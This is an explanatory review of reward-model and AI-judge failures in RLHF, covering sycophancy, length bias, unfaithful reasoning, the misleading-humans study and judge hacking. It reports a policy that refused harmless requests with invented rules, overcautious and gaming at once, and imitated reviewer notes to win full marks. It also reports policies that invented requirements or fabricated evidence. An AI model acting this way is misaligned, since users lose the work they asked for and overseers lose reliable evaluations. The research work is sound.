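In a related test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers. They checked whether the reward models favoured higher confidence on the questions those models could answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and practically zero for DeBERTa.

These tests used one stock phrase on questions with known answers, so the numbers may not apply to a carefully qualified paragraph of medical advice. The team also didn't train policies on the scores to measure how much overconfidence would result.

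The results for length were less uniform. For GSM8K problems, the team had a small language model write a correct solution averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and a padded version of the correct one averaging 477. The reward models then had to score the correct solution above the wrong one.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
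| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell the short correct solutions from the wrong ones, and it seemed accurate when the correct ones were padded because it rewarded length. The four newer models had the opposite fault and penalized length. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this went too far. A padded solution is arguably worse, so some penalty is fair, but it shouldn't score below a solution with the wrong result. Depending on the reward model, a false answer can therefore gain from being either long or short.

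A judge can count the words, details and hedges in a single answer, but it can't determine from that answer alone whether the confidence is justified. That requires collecting many answers in which the policy expresses certainty and counting how many are right.

### Agreeing with the user

Sometimes the prompt contains the false claim. A user might write, "I'm fairly sure the Suez Canal opened in 1879. Is that right?" An answer that agrees is pleasant to read and fits the prompt closely, so it may score well even under a reward model that takes the question into account. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth.

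Human preferences are one reason wrong answers can score well. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data that Anthropic collected. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing against preference models sometimes produced answers that agreed with the user but were less truthful.

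According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a bias among the people who label the data first teaches the reward model to favor agreement, and training the policy on that reward then strengthens the policy's tendency to agree. Suppose people choose a false but agreeable answer over a true correction in 60% of comparisons. To match them, a Bradley–Terry reward model must score the agreeable answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If developers then use best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring candidate, the agreeable answer wins every time both kinds are among the candidates, not 60% of the time.

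Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is gentler, but it can have much the same effect. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy's odds of agreeing are the original policy's odds multiplied by e^(gap/β). If the original policy agreed in 20% of cases and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 14.4, so a modest preference among the labellers leads the policy to agree in about 94% of cases.

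Fein and colleagues tested their five reward models for this by adding a suggested answer to the user's message. They kept only questions on which a model had given the correct answer the highest score when there was no suggestion, so a lack of knowledge couldn't excuse a change. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user this often:

- Skywork, Qwen 8B: 23.7%
- Skywork, Llama 8B: 30.8%
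- Skywork, Qwen 0.6B: 43.1%
- AllenAI, Llama 8B: 58.3%
- DeBERTa: 63.3%

The AllenAI model agreed with 58.3% of incorrect suggestions, when it should have agreed with none. It also agreed with 99.6% of correct ones, so it mostly followed the user whether or not the user was right. This fault is hard to remove because agreement is often the right response, and Fein and colleagues found no simple edit to the models that reduced harmful agreement without a drawback.

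A judge grading one answer can see that it repeats the user's claim. If the judge has the knowledge to recognize the claim as false, it can mark the answer down, although these results show that it may not. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether the policy agreed because the claim was correct or because the user stated it. Finding out requires asking the policy the same question without the user's opinion and checking whether the answer changes.

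### Explanations that leave out the real reason

The same difficulty affects answers that include their reasoning. In a 2025 experiment with reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, researchers added cues to exam questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. For each question where the cue had changed a model's answer, they sampled responses until they had two with the same final answer, one that described the cue's influence and one that left it out.

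GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated each response separately from 0 to 10 and was told to rate responses higher if they followed the user's instructions. The response that concealed the influence won 63% of the time for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model. Across four types of cue, its win rate ranged from 65% to 100%, with wide margins of error, so the exact size of the preference is uncertain.

Part of this preference may have been legitimate. Some prompts told the model not to let the cue sway it, so admitting to being swayed also meant admitting to disobedience. But the preference also appeared with the professor cue, which came with no such instruction. The researchers had no access to the reward models behind the systems they tested, so GPT-4o was only a stand-in.

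This experiment concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects what decided the answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Both responses in a pair gave the same final answer, which could be right or wrong, so a program that checked only that answer would have rewarded them equally. From the prompt and response, the judge could tell whether the response mentioned the cue, but not whether the cue had affected the answer, because that takes a second run without the cue. A policy trained on such ratings would learn not to mention the cue, even though mentioning it might have warned a reader to check the answer.

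### When the labellers were persuaded

A reward model can also learn to score false answers highly from labelers who believed them. The model may then be predicting its labels correctly, and a test against held-out human labels won't reveal the error, because the people who wrote those labels could be misled in the same way.

People discount hedged answers, much as reward models do. In one condition of the experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI system decided when to hedge. When it mistakenly hedged a correct answer, the share of people accepting that answer fell from 87% to 49%, although the differences in this condition weren't statistically significant. When the researchers placed hedges only on wrong answers, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct answers fell only slightly. Hedges can therefore help people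 when they are placed on wrong answers, but a policy can't learn where to place them from labels that penalize every hedge.

In the best-known experiment on persuasion, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. Their paper is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the main task, a 7-billion-parameter model received a question about a long passage and two possible answers, then had to choose one and argue for it. The team trained it against two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from general chat preferences. For comparison, they also trained a coding model to pass the two simplest tests for each programming problem.

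They then hired people to judge the outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions per task. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and ten programmers had ten minutes per program. The rates at which people accepted wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it could answer doesn't distort the comparison.

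| Training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently, picked out helpful fragments of the passage and invented more believable evidence, including statistics. Training removed faults that a judge can notice without knowing the facts, such as the self-contradictions that had been common in the model's arguments for wrong answers.

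The most important follow-up disputes how much this shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the original code and found that the reward models scored the question, the two options and the argument without ever receiving the passage, so they had no way to reward the correct choice. The policy did receive passages, but the code cut them from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When the critics repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

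Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model, using a newer language model, step-by-step reasoning and full passages for both the policy and the judge. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they kept the newer model but removed the full passages, accuracy stayed near chance. They do not count this as reward hacking, because they define hacking as a rising reward with falling accuracy. A reward that rises while accuracy stays at chance would still count as hacking in the wider sense of a higher score without better work.

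The original team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They said that many developers still have to cut long inputs, and that the team had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The second point reasonably describes some human labelling, but the original paper hadn't mentioned the choice, and its human judges did have the passage.

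The critics reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people, so the finding that the trained model's wrong answers fooled more readers still stands for that model. But it is poor evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect when the judge and the policy have the material they need, and better evidence about a judge that can't check the facts. The judge in the study could assess whether an argument was coherent and contained a quotation, but it couldn't check whether the quotation was real because it didn't have the passage.

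## Answers that break the instruction and still score well

Judges often give high scores to answers that disobey the prompt, and a policy can learn to exploit this. Broken instructions should be easier to catch than false dates, because the judge's input contains both the instruction and the answer. If a prompt asks for two sentences and the answer runs to three paragraphs, a judge can detect the error without outside knowledge.

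### A polished answer to a slightly different instruction

Early test sets for AI judges contained many pairs in which neither answer was really better. One prompt asked for a yes-or-no question, and a question about having lunch was labeled better than one about attending a meeting. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) excluded such pairs from LLMBar, the test they built for *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Each of its 419 items has a prompt, an answer that follows the instruction and an answer that doesn't. When team members who hadn't written the items judged a sample of 80, they agreed with one another 94% of the time.

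The Natural set has 100 items from existing preference data, which the team edited until one answer was objectively better. In the other 319 items, which are adversarial, the disobedient answer usually looks better than the obedient one.

The largest adversarial set, Neighbor, has 134 items. For each prompt, the team searched the same dataset for a prompt that was closely related but asked for something else. A small model, LLaMA-7B, answered the real prompt. The competing answer was the one the dataset already held for the related prompt, usually from a stronger model or a person. In one item the prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and the related prompt asks how to calculate the surface area of a cube. The obedient answer is "96". The other explains the formula in full sentences and never gives a number. (LLaMA-7B had actually answered 144, which the researchers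 corrected by hand.)

For the 92 GPTInst items, GPT-4 wrote the related prompt and ChatGPT answered it, so a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" is paired with a fluent explanation of "bigger fish to fry". For the 47 GPTOut items, the researchers asked GPT-4 for answers that looked right but didn't help. Most of its attempts were either correct or plainly bad, so the set is small. The researchers wrote the last 46 items, called Manual, themselves. One asks what happened in Catalonia on 1 October 2017. The answer that follows the instruction says there was an independence referendum, while the other is a paragraph about the region's culture, economy and politics that doesn't mention the vote.

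The team then had ChatGPT judge each candidate item eight times, using four prompts and both orders of the answers, and dropped the item if most of its verdicts were right. This guaranteed low scores for ChatGPT and probably lowered the scores of other judges that tend to prefer the same answers. The table gives the percentage of items on which each judge preferred the obedient answer, using a plain prompt. The last row shows a reward model trained on human preferences.

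| Judge | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 |
| ChatGPT | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| Reward model | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

A judge that looked only at style would score about 50% on Contrast Instructions but well below that here, where the wrong answer is usually more attractive. Three of these five judges scored below 40% on Neighbor. GPT-4 did about as well across the adversarial sets when it graded each answer alone (74.0% on average) as when it compared them (73.1%).

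GPT-4's adversarial average rose to 80.8% when it was told to put precise execution of the instruction first and to mark down answers containing more or less than requested. Asking it to explain itself before choosing brought the average back down to 76.6%, because it often argued for the more polished answer in its explanations.

The rules did not help enough when the prompt explicitly constrained the wording of the answer. Zeng and colleagues built another set in which the prompt said that meeting the constraint mattered more than the quality of the answer. With the rules, GPT-4 chose the answer that met the constraint 46.6% of the time, below the 50% expected from random choice. A short program could have checked constraints of this kind.

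### Judges that miss the violation

LLMBar is still hard for judges small enough to run during training. *VERA* (2026) describes a way of training judges with periodic updates, which raised accuracy on the adversarial items from 59.6% to 65.0% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 57.1% to 70.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Both judges still scored lower than GPT-4 did in 2023 with a plain prompt.

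LLMBar mainly tests whether polish distracts a judge. A judge may also fail to notice that an answer broke the instruction. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 842 prompts that contain about five constraints each. The same language model wrote all the answers to a given prompt, to reduce the effect of differences in style. Where possible, programs recorded which constraints each answer met, and human annotators recorded the rest. The benchmark reports separate F1 scores for kept and broken constraints. Each score combines how often the judge is right when it gives that verdict with how many of the actual cases it finds.

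| Judge | Kept constraints | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.848 | 0.282 |

The left-hand column makes the weaker judges look better than they are. The answers kept 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that marked every constraint as kept without reading anything would score about 0.85 on kept constraints and 0 on broken ones. The two Qwen3 models score close to that.

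*SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, reports the opposite pattern. Its four judges were better at detecting broken constraints than at confirming kept ones. The difference may come from the test answers, which Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 wrote to satisfy or violate a constraint on purpose. A deliberate violation is probably more obvious than an accidental one. One of the four judges, gpt-oss-120b, is also the gold judge in the experiment that follows.

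### Training against judges that follow LLMBar's rules

Liu and colleagues adapted the prompt for their single-answer judges from LLMBar, including its rules about following instructions precisely, and added a warning about text written to win a high score. The experiment tested whether this good advice would still work once a policy was training against the judge.

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning, and this allowed the team to train smaller judges on its reasoning as well as its grades. It graded about 164,000 answers that various language models had written. The team then trained two kinds of judge from Qwen3 models. A direct judge learned to output the grade immediately. A reasoning judge first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, and then practised with GRPO, using the reward

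1 − (its grade − gold grade)² / 81.

The 81 is the square of the largest possible error, since grades run from 0 to 9. A grade that is three points off earns 0.89, and a reply without a valid grade earns −1. This second stage mostly taught the judges to finish their replies properly. It cut the share of malformed replies from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Each finished judge then supplied the reward for training three policies, which started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that were not in the judges' training data. During training, the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

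Most policies trained with direct judges of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but the gold judge's grades rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger direct judges led to a higher peak and a later collapse, but none prevented the collapse. The Llama policy hacked the 14B judge in much the same way at all four strengths of KL penalty the team tried.

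On a graph, the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to solve the problem. Policies trained with them also earned nearly full marks from their own judge, but the gold judge's grades rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A 1.7B reasoning judge only made the decline in the gold judge's grades less severe. The team found out what had happened with the larger judges only by reading the answers.

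### A refusal that earned full marks

The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. Its answers began by declining the request, claiming that the platform's usage rules forbade it. They then included a line that imitated the end of the answer, followed by text in the style of a reviewer's note approving of the refusal. Next, they listed the supposed rules, which banned exactly what the user wanted, and ended by repeating that the refusal was right. Liu and colleagues checked 100 answers by hand and found that the policy used this strategy consistently.

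In the printed example, a user asks for at least 350 words about which habits to change in order to become successful. The request is harmless, but the answer is a refusal that cites nonexistent rules. The gold judge classified it as a refusal but accepted it as correct on the grounds that the rules disallowed the essay. Its reasoning also mentioned the answer's offer of other help. It cited the instruction that an answer should contain no more and no less than the user asked for, but concluded that this didn't count against refusing a forbidden request. The judge found no adversarial content and gave the answer a 9.

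So the judge noticed the disobedience but accepted a false excuse for it, whereas a weak judge in *IF-RewardBench* overlooks a broken constraint. Refusing is the right response to some requests, and whether it was right here depended on what the platform allows. The judge had no copy of the platform's rules, so its only information about them came from the answer it was grading. The false date for the Suez Canal caused a similar problem, but in this case the judge had an obvious clue. The supposed rules appeared only between the markers that enclosed the answer, and the judge's instructions said to treat everything between those markers as part of the answer.

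The trick is also easy to reinforce in training because one refusal template, with the details changed, works for almost any prompt, whereas writing an essay and fixing code take different skills. Once a few answers in this style had earned top grades, GRPO would have made the style more probable on all prompts, which would explain why the gold grades rose so suddenly after a slow start. A team that stopped training at step 600 might therefore never have seen the problem.

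Liu and colleagues tried to fix the gold judge's instructions by changing their format and wording, adding rules aimed at this pattern, and putting further rules in the system message, which the model is supposed to prioritize. The judge still failed to detect the pattern, even though OpenAI had trained it with such attacks in mind.

### Why a second judge was fooled too

To check whether the trick worked on more than one model, the team ran the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The judge, the prompts and the grading method all differed from those in training. The benchmark has 250 creative writing prompts, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline, and 500 hard prompts, mostly about programming and maths, with o3-mini as the baseline. A score of 50% means a model does as well as the baseline, after an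 adjustment for style.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

On creative writing, a small model that refuses to write scored as high as DeepSeek-R1 and higher than Gemini 2.5. GPT-4.1 probably misjudged many of the answers to hard prompts too, even though the small model scored only 39.1% there. A model built on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama scored just 8.2% (last row), so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model should have scored very little.

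GPT-4.1 had not learned from gpt-oss-120b, so the weakness can't be just a quirk of one model's training. Both judges receive the user's request, the grading instructions and the answer as one long text and have to track how much authority each part has, so an answer that imitates the other parts can confuse them. The clearest evidence comes from a policy that the team trained with a side-by-side judge. The policy's answers contained invented requirements, which GPT-4.1 mistook for the user's. A refusal that quotes invented rules probably works the same way, by making the rival answer look like a violation.

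The benchmark's instructions may explain part of the gap between 89.6% and 39.1%. On hard prompts, GPT-4.1 must write its own answer before it looks at the other two, and doing the task first may make it less likely to accept that the task was forbidden. The creative writing instructions leave out this step. But the hard prompts also have a stronger baseline and a different kind of question, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of the gap comes from the extra step.

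However, the policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 didn't do nearly as well on Arena-Hard-V2, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. The transfer to GPT-4.1 shows that a trick learned against one judge can work on another, but not how often this happens.

### Agreement did not predict what happened in training

A developer choosing between these judges would normally look at their agreement with the gold judge on the 738 ordinary examples. The table shows that agreement alongside the results of training, according to the gold judge.

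| Training judge | Agreement | Policies trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | 87.82 | Severe hacking |
| Direct, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Severe hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.34 | High gold grades |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.94 | High gold grades |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation | 85.99 | Hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, without imitation | 85.10 | Hacking |

The judge with the highest agreement was a direct judge with rubrics. For each prompt, the gold judge had written a numbered list of things to check, and the 14B judge received this list both during its own training and while grading the policies. The rubrics raised an untrained 14B model's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90, but the trained judge's by less than two points, and policies still exploited the trained judge. Training with the 4B reasoning judge, whose agreement was almost four points lower, produced policies that the gold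 judge scored very highly.

The last two rows show judges that reasoned in writing but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. The team trained them with GRPO alone, rewarding them for matching the gold grades. At 4 billion parameters, this lowered agreement by less than one point, but the policies still ended up hacking their judge, as policies trained with direct judges had. Untrained Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge, also did little to improve the policies, although it quickly gave them higher grades.

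The amount of reasoning also mattered. The team trained three versions of the 8B reasoning judge on reasoning of different lengths. The low-effort version wrote about 43 tokens before its grade and had an agreement of 79.88. The medium version wrote about 200 tokens and reached 85.99, and the high version, which is the one in the table, wrote about 980. Policies hacked the low-effort judge most severely. The medium-effort judge led to stronger policies, especially when training started from Qwen2.5, but on average the gold judge still graded them below the policies trained with the high-effort judge. Agreement and gold grades rose together in this comparison, so agreement is of some use, but it couldn't separate judges that were only a few points apart, and developers often have to choose between judges that close.

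The 738 examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, so they probably included nothing like a refusal that quotes invented rules.

### What a fooled gold judge means for other experiments

Liu and colleagues took their design from a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a gold model also stands in for human judgement. Such experiments detect hacking by comparing the training judge's scores with the gold model's during training. If a policy exploits an error that only the training judge makes, the training score rises while the gold score falls. If the gold model makes the same error, both scores rise, just as they would if the answers had really improved. A falling gold score is good evidence of hacking, but a rising one is only weak evidence against it.

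The two judges were especially likely to share errors because one had learned from the other. Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning is essential for training an effective reasoning judge. A less encouraging explanation also fits their results. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning may also pick up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to exploit one judge can exploit both. The judges trained on grades alone would then have had different weaknesses, and the gold judge would have given low grades to the policies that exploited them. Both explanations could be partly true. The slow rise in gold grades before the jump might have been real improvement, but confirming that would require a judge that the policies couldn't exploit.

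A gold model's grades are not enough evidence that a judge resists hacking, particularly if the gold model also produced the training data. Adding a second AI judge is not enough by itself either, since GPT-4.1 would have passed these policies too. Reading a few dozen answers exposed this trick, but it might not expose a subtler one.

Another option is to use tasks with known answers, so that the policy's real performance can be measured without a judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K maths problems. A judge saw each problem and solution, but not the correct result, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "yes" when asked whether the final answer was right. A program then compared the answers with the known results. The table shows a policy with half a billion parameters trained against three judges from the same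 family. The cut-off for accepting a solution is set at the level where the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions before training.

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Wrong solutions accepted late in training | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% → 33% |

All three judges rated the trained policy's answers more highly, but the answers were no more accurate. The judge may not have caused the flat accuracy in the last row, since rewarding this small policy for correct answers didn't produce a detectable gain either. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, however, the same training with correct answers as the reward raised accuracy by about 5 points, while training with judges gave no clear improvement.

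These results also qualify the lesson about agreement. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, judges that were better at telling right from wrong solutions before training were generally fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a wide margin of error). Wang's judges differed a great deal in quality, while most of the judges in Liu and colleagues' table are within five points of one another. A test on fixed answers can therefore rule out a bad judge, but it was less useful for choosing between similar ones, even in Wang's experiment. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge were almost equally good at the start, but late in training the Qwen judge accepted 86% of the small policy's wrong solutions and the Llama judge 76%.

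## Scoring answers one at a time or side by side

The refusals that fooled the gold judge also fooled GPT-4.1, although the gold judge graded each answer alone and GPT-4.1 compared it with another. Neither format makes a judge reliable, but they fail in different ways. Grading answers separately can show that none is good enough. Comparing two answers can help a judge notice a fault it would otherwise miss, but can also distract it from one it would have caught.

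### When every answer fails

Suppose a policy answers the question about red wine on a wool carpet twice, once with the essay on how wool carpets are made and once with a history of wine-making. A judge that grades each answer alone, from 0 to 9, can give both a 1. A judge that has to name the better answer must pick one, and its verdict doesn't show whether both answers were useless or both were excellent. If the reward is the share of rivals that an answer beats, one useless answer gets the maximum reward of 1 and the other gets 0.

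The absolute grade helps a developer who is filtering training data or who would rather return no answer than a bad one. GRPO makes much less use of the absolute grade because it subtracts the group's mean. Grades of 2, 2, 2 and 3 give advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, and so do grades of 8, 8, 8 and 9. If every answer in a group fails, GRPO still reinforces those graded above the mean, unless the single-answer judge gives them all the same grade.

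Win rates also make training harder to follow. Each comparison produces one win, so the average win rate in a group is always one half, whether the policy is getting better or worse. When Liu and colleagues trained a policy with a side-by-side judge, they tracked its progress by comparing its answers with those of a fixed model, GPT-4o.

A judge that reads two answers side by side can score each one instead of picking a winner, which lets it mark both as failures. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) used such a judge in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, with scores from 0 to 10.

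### What a second answer reveals and what it hides

Here is another answer to the question about the carpet: "Blot the stain, dab it with diluted household bleach and rinse." It is short, clear and on topic, but it would ruin the carpet because bleach damages wool. A judge that scores this answer alone may miss the problem and give it an 8. Suppose the judge also sees a second answer: "Blot the stain, then dab it with cold water and a little mild detergent. Don't use bleach, which damages wool." The two answers contradict each other about bleach, which gives the judge a reason to check whether it is safe on wool. If the judge gets this right, it will probably give the first answer a lower score.

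The same comparison can expose an omission. An answer that recommends detergent but doesn't warn about bleach seems complete until the judge reads one that does.

A contradiction only shows that at least one answer is wrong. The two answers about the Suez Canal, 1869 and 1879, also contradict each other, but this doesn't help a judge that lacks the correct date pick the right one. The false answer's confident tone and extra details may then lead it to choose wrongly.

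Showing a judge a second answer can hide an error in the first, as with the request for a two-sentence explanation of why leaves turn yellow. A judge that reads the three-paragraph answer alone can compare it only with the prompt, which asks for two sentences. Beside an obedient answer, the long one offers more because it covers chlorophyll, the other pigments and the shorter days, and the two-sentence answer seems incomplete. Asking which answer is better draws attention to their differences, and length and polish are the easiest to notice. Nie and colleagues tried to prevent this problem in their preference models by filtering the training pairs according to how much the two answers differed in length and number of emojis.

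When a reward model scores answers separately, neither answer affects the other's score, and the model can compare them only by subtraction, r(x, y1) − r(x, y2). A judge that reads both answers produces a verdict, s(x, y1, y2), that need not be the difference between two separate scores, so the verdict can reflect the contradiction about bleach. Reading both answers also makes three new kinds of error possible.

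First, the verdicts can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Each answer then has a win rate of one half, so the comparisons provide no training signal.

The judge may also favour whichever answer it reads first. Let d be its real preference for answer 1 over answer 2, and let δ be a bonus for coming first. Its preference for the first answer it reads is d + δ when that is answer 1 and −d + δ when it is answer 2. Half the difference between these is d, so the bonus cancels. *ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) built this calculation into a model that compares pictures of vehicles in generated driving videos. Aggarwal's team had their judge read every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Both methods remove a constant bonus, but not one that depends on the answers.

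The third error is the most useful to a policy. An answer scored alone can raise only its own score, but in a side-by-side comparison it can also lower its rival's, for example by stating a made-up requirement that the rival doesn't meet.

### How GRPO magnifies small differences

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can give tiny differences in score the same weight as large ones. This matters most when the answers are equally good.

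| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1, 7.0, 7.0, 6.9 | 7.0 | 0.07 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 9, 7, 7, 5 | 7.0 | 1.41 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

The second group contains a very good answer and a poor one, while the first may contain four equally good answers that the judge scored slightly differently by mistake. Unless all the scores in a group are equal, the squares of its advantages always average 1, so the advantages are just as large overall when the differences in score are unimportant.

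Random errors do limited harm because they favour different kinds of answer in different groups, so over many prompts the updates mostly cancel. A consistent error does more harm. If a judge adds 0.1 to the score of the more confident answer, that answer scores higher in every group whose answers are otherwise equal. The policy can then learn to sound confident as fast as it would learn a real improvement worth two points.

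*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) studies this problem as "oversensitivity", which means giving different scores to equally good answers. It tests four leading reward models on the "Ties" part of RewardBench 2, where a prompt can have several correct answers. Someone who asks for a colour of the rainbow, for example, should be equally happy with "green" and "blue". RewardBench 2's measure allows correct answers to have different scores if the differences are small compared with the gap between correct and wrong answers. According to the paper, whether this is reasonable depends on how training uses the scores. If "green" scores 7, "blue" scores 6 and a wrong answer scores 1, the reward model has separated right from wrong well. But if a group contains only "green" and "blue", GRPO will push the policy towards "green" at full strength.

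*Discretizing Reward Models* addresses this by grouping similar scores and treating them as equal. The paper measures how well a reward model separates better answers from worse ones and how well it avoids separating equal ones. Clustering improved the average of the two measures for all four models. In the table above, a suitable cluster width would turn the first group into four equal scores, so GRPO would not change the policy. However, clustering also removes real differences smaller than the cluster width.

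Zhang and colleagues argue that training on separate scores can turn negligible differences into misleading signals, so they propose comparing answers side by side and training on win rates instead. Forcing a judge to choose between answers doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the judge has a slight but consistent order of preference among four equally good answers, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO would turn these into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the judge's trivial preferences would still produce a full-strength update.

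Zhang's team added a rule that does help, because it ignores weak preferences. The rule counts a win only if the comparison model gives it a probability above 0.85. But a developer could apply the same rule to separate scores from a Bradley–Terry reward model, where a probability of 0.85 corresponds to a lead of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73. If the scores in the table came from such a model, the first group would have no wins, and the second would have win rates of 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.

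The team also describes win rates as inherently robust to systematic biases in the reward model. That claim seems too strong for text. A judge that favors long answers will tend to favor them in every comparison, so the longest answer in the group will tend to have the highest win rate.

### A pairwise loss is a separate choice

"Pairwise" can also describe how a reward model is trained, which causes confusion. The usual reward model learns from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry loss, then scores one answer at a time. A developer who starts with a numerical grade for each answer can train on either the grades themselves or the differences between them.

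Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare the two mathematically. Write f(x, y) for the score being learned and g for an observed grade. The pointwise method makes the average of

(f(x, y) − g)²

as small as possible. The pairwise method does the same for

([f(x, y1) − f(x, y2)] − [g1 − g2])²,

where both answers respond to the same prompt. Each method produces a function f that scores an answer alone.

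They assume that the true reward is the sum of a part the model can learn and a part that depends only on the prompt, like a(x) in the earlier split of a score. The second part may be too complicated for the model to represent, which can mislead the pointwise method. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model can use only an answer's length, and that people grade answers about holidays more generously than answers about tax.

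| Prompt | Length in hundreds of words | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | 1 | 4 |
| Tax | 2 | 3 |
| Holidays | 4 | 8 |
| Holidays | 5 | 7 |

For each prompt, the longer answer gets the lower grade. But the holiday answers are longer and get higher grades, so a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 1.1 points for every extra hundred words, and the pointwise model learns to prefer long answers. The pairwise method uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so it correctly learns that every extra hundred words lowers the grade by one point.

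Lee's team shows that this advantage holds more generally when the model chooses from a finite set of possible functions. Their upper limit on the pointwise method's error includes a term for what the method can't represent, which more data doesn't remove. The limit for the pairwise method has no such term. They also construct a case where the pointwise method fails and the pairwise one succeeds.

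For linear models, however, neither method is always better. The pairwise method removes the bias caused by the prompt, but its estimates may vary more from one dataset to the next. Subtracting one noisy grade from another doubles the variance of the noise if the errors are independent. The differences also contain little information when the answers to each prompt are nearly alike in the features that the model uses. If the tax answers had been 100 and 101 words long, the model could have learned almost nothing about length from the pair. When the bias caused by the prompt is small, the pointwise method can do better.

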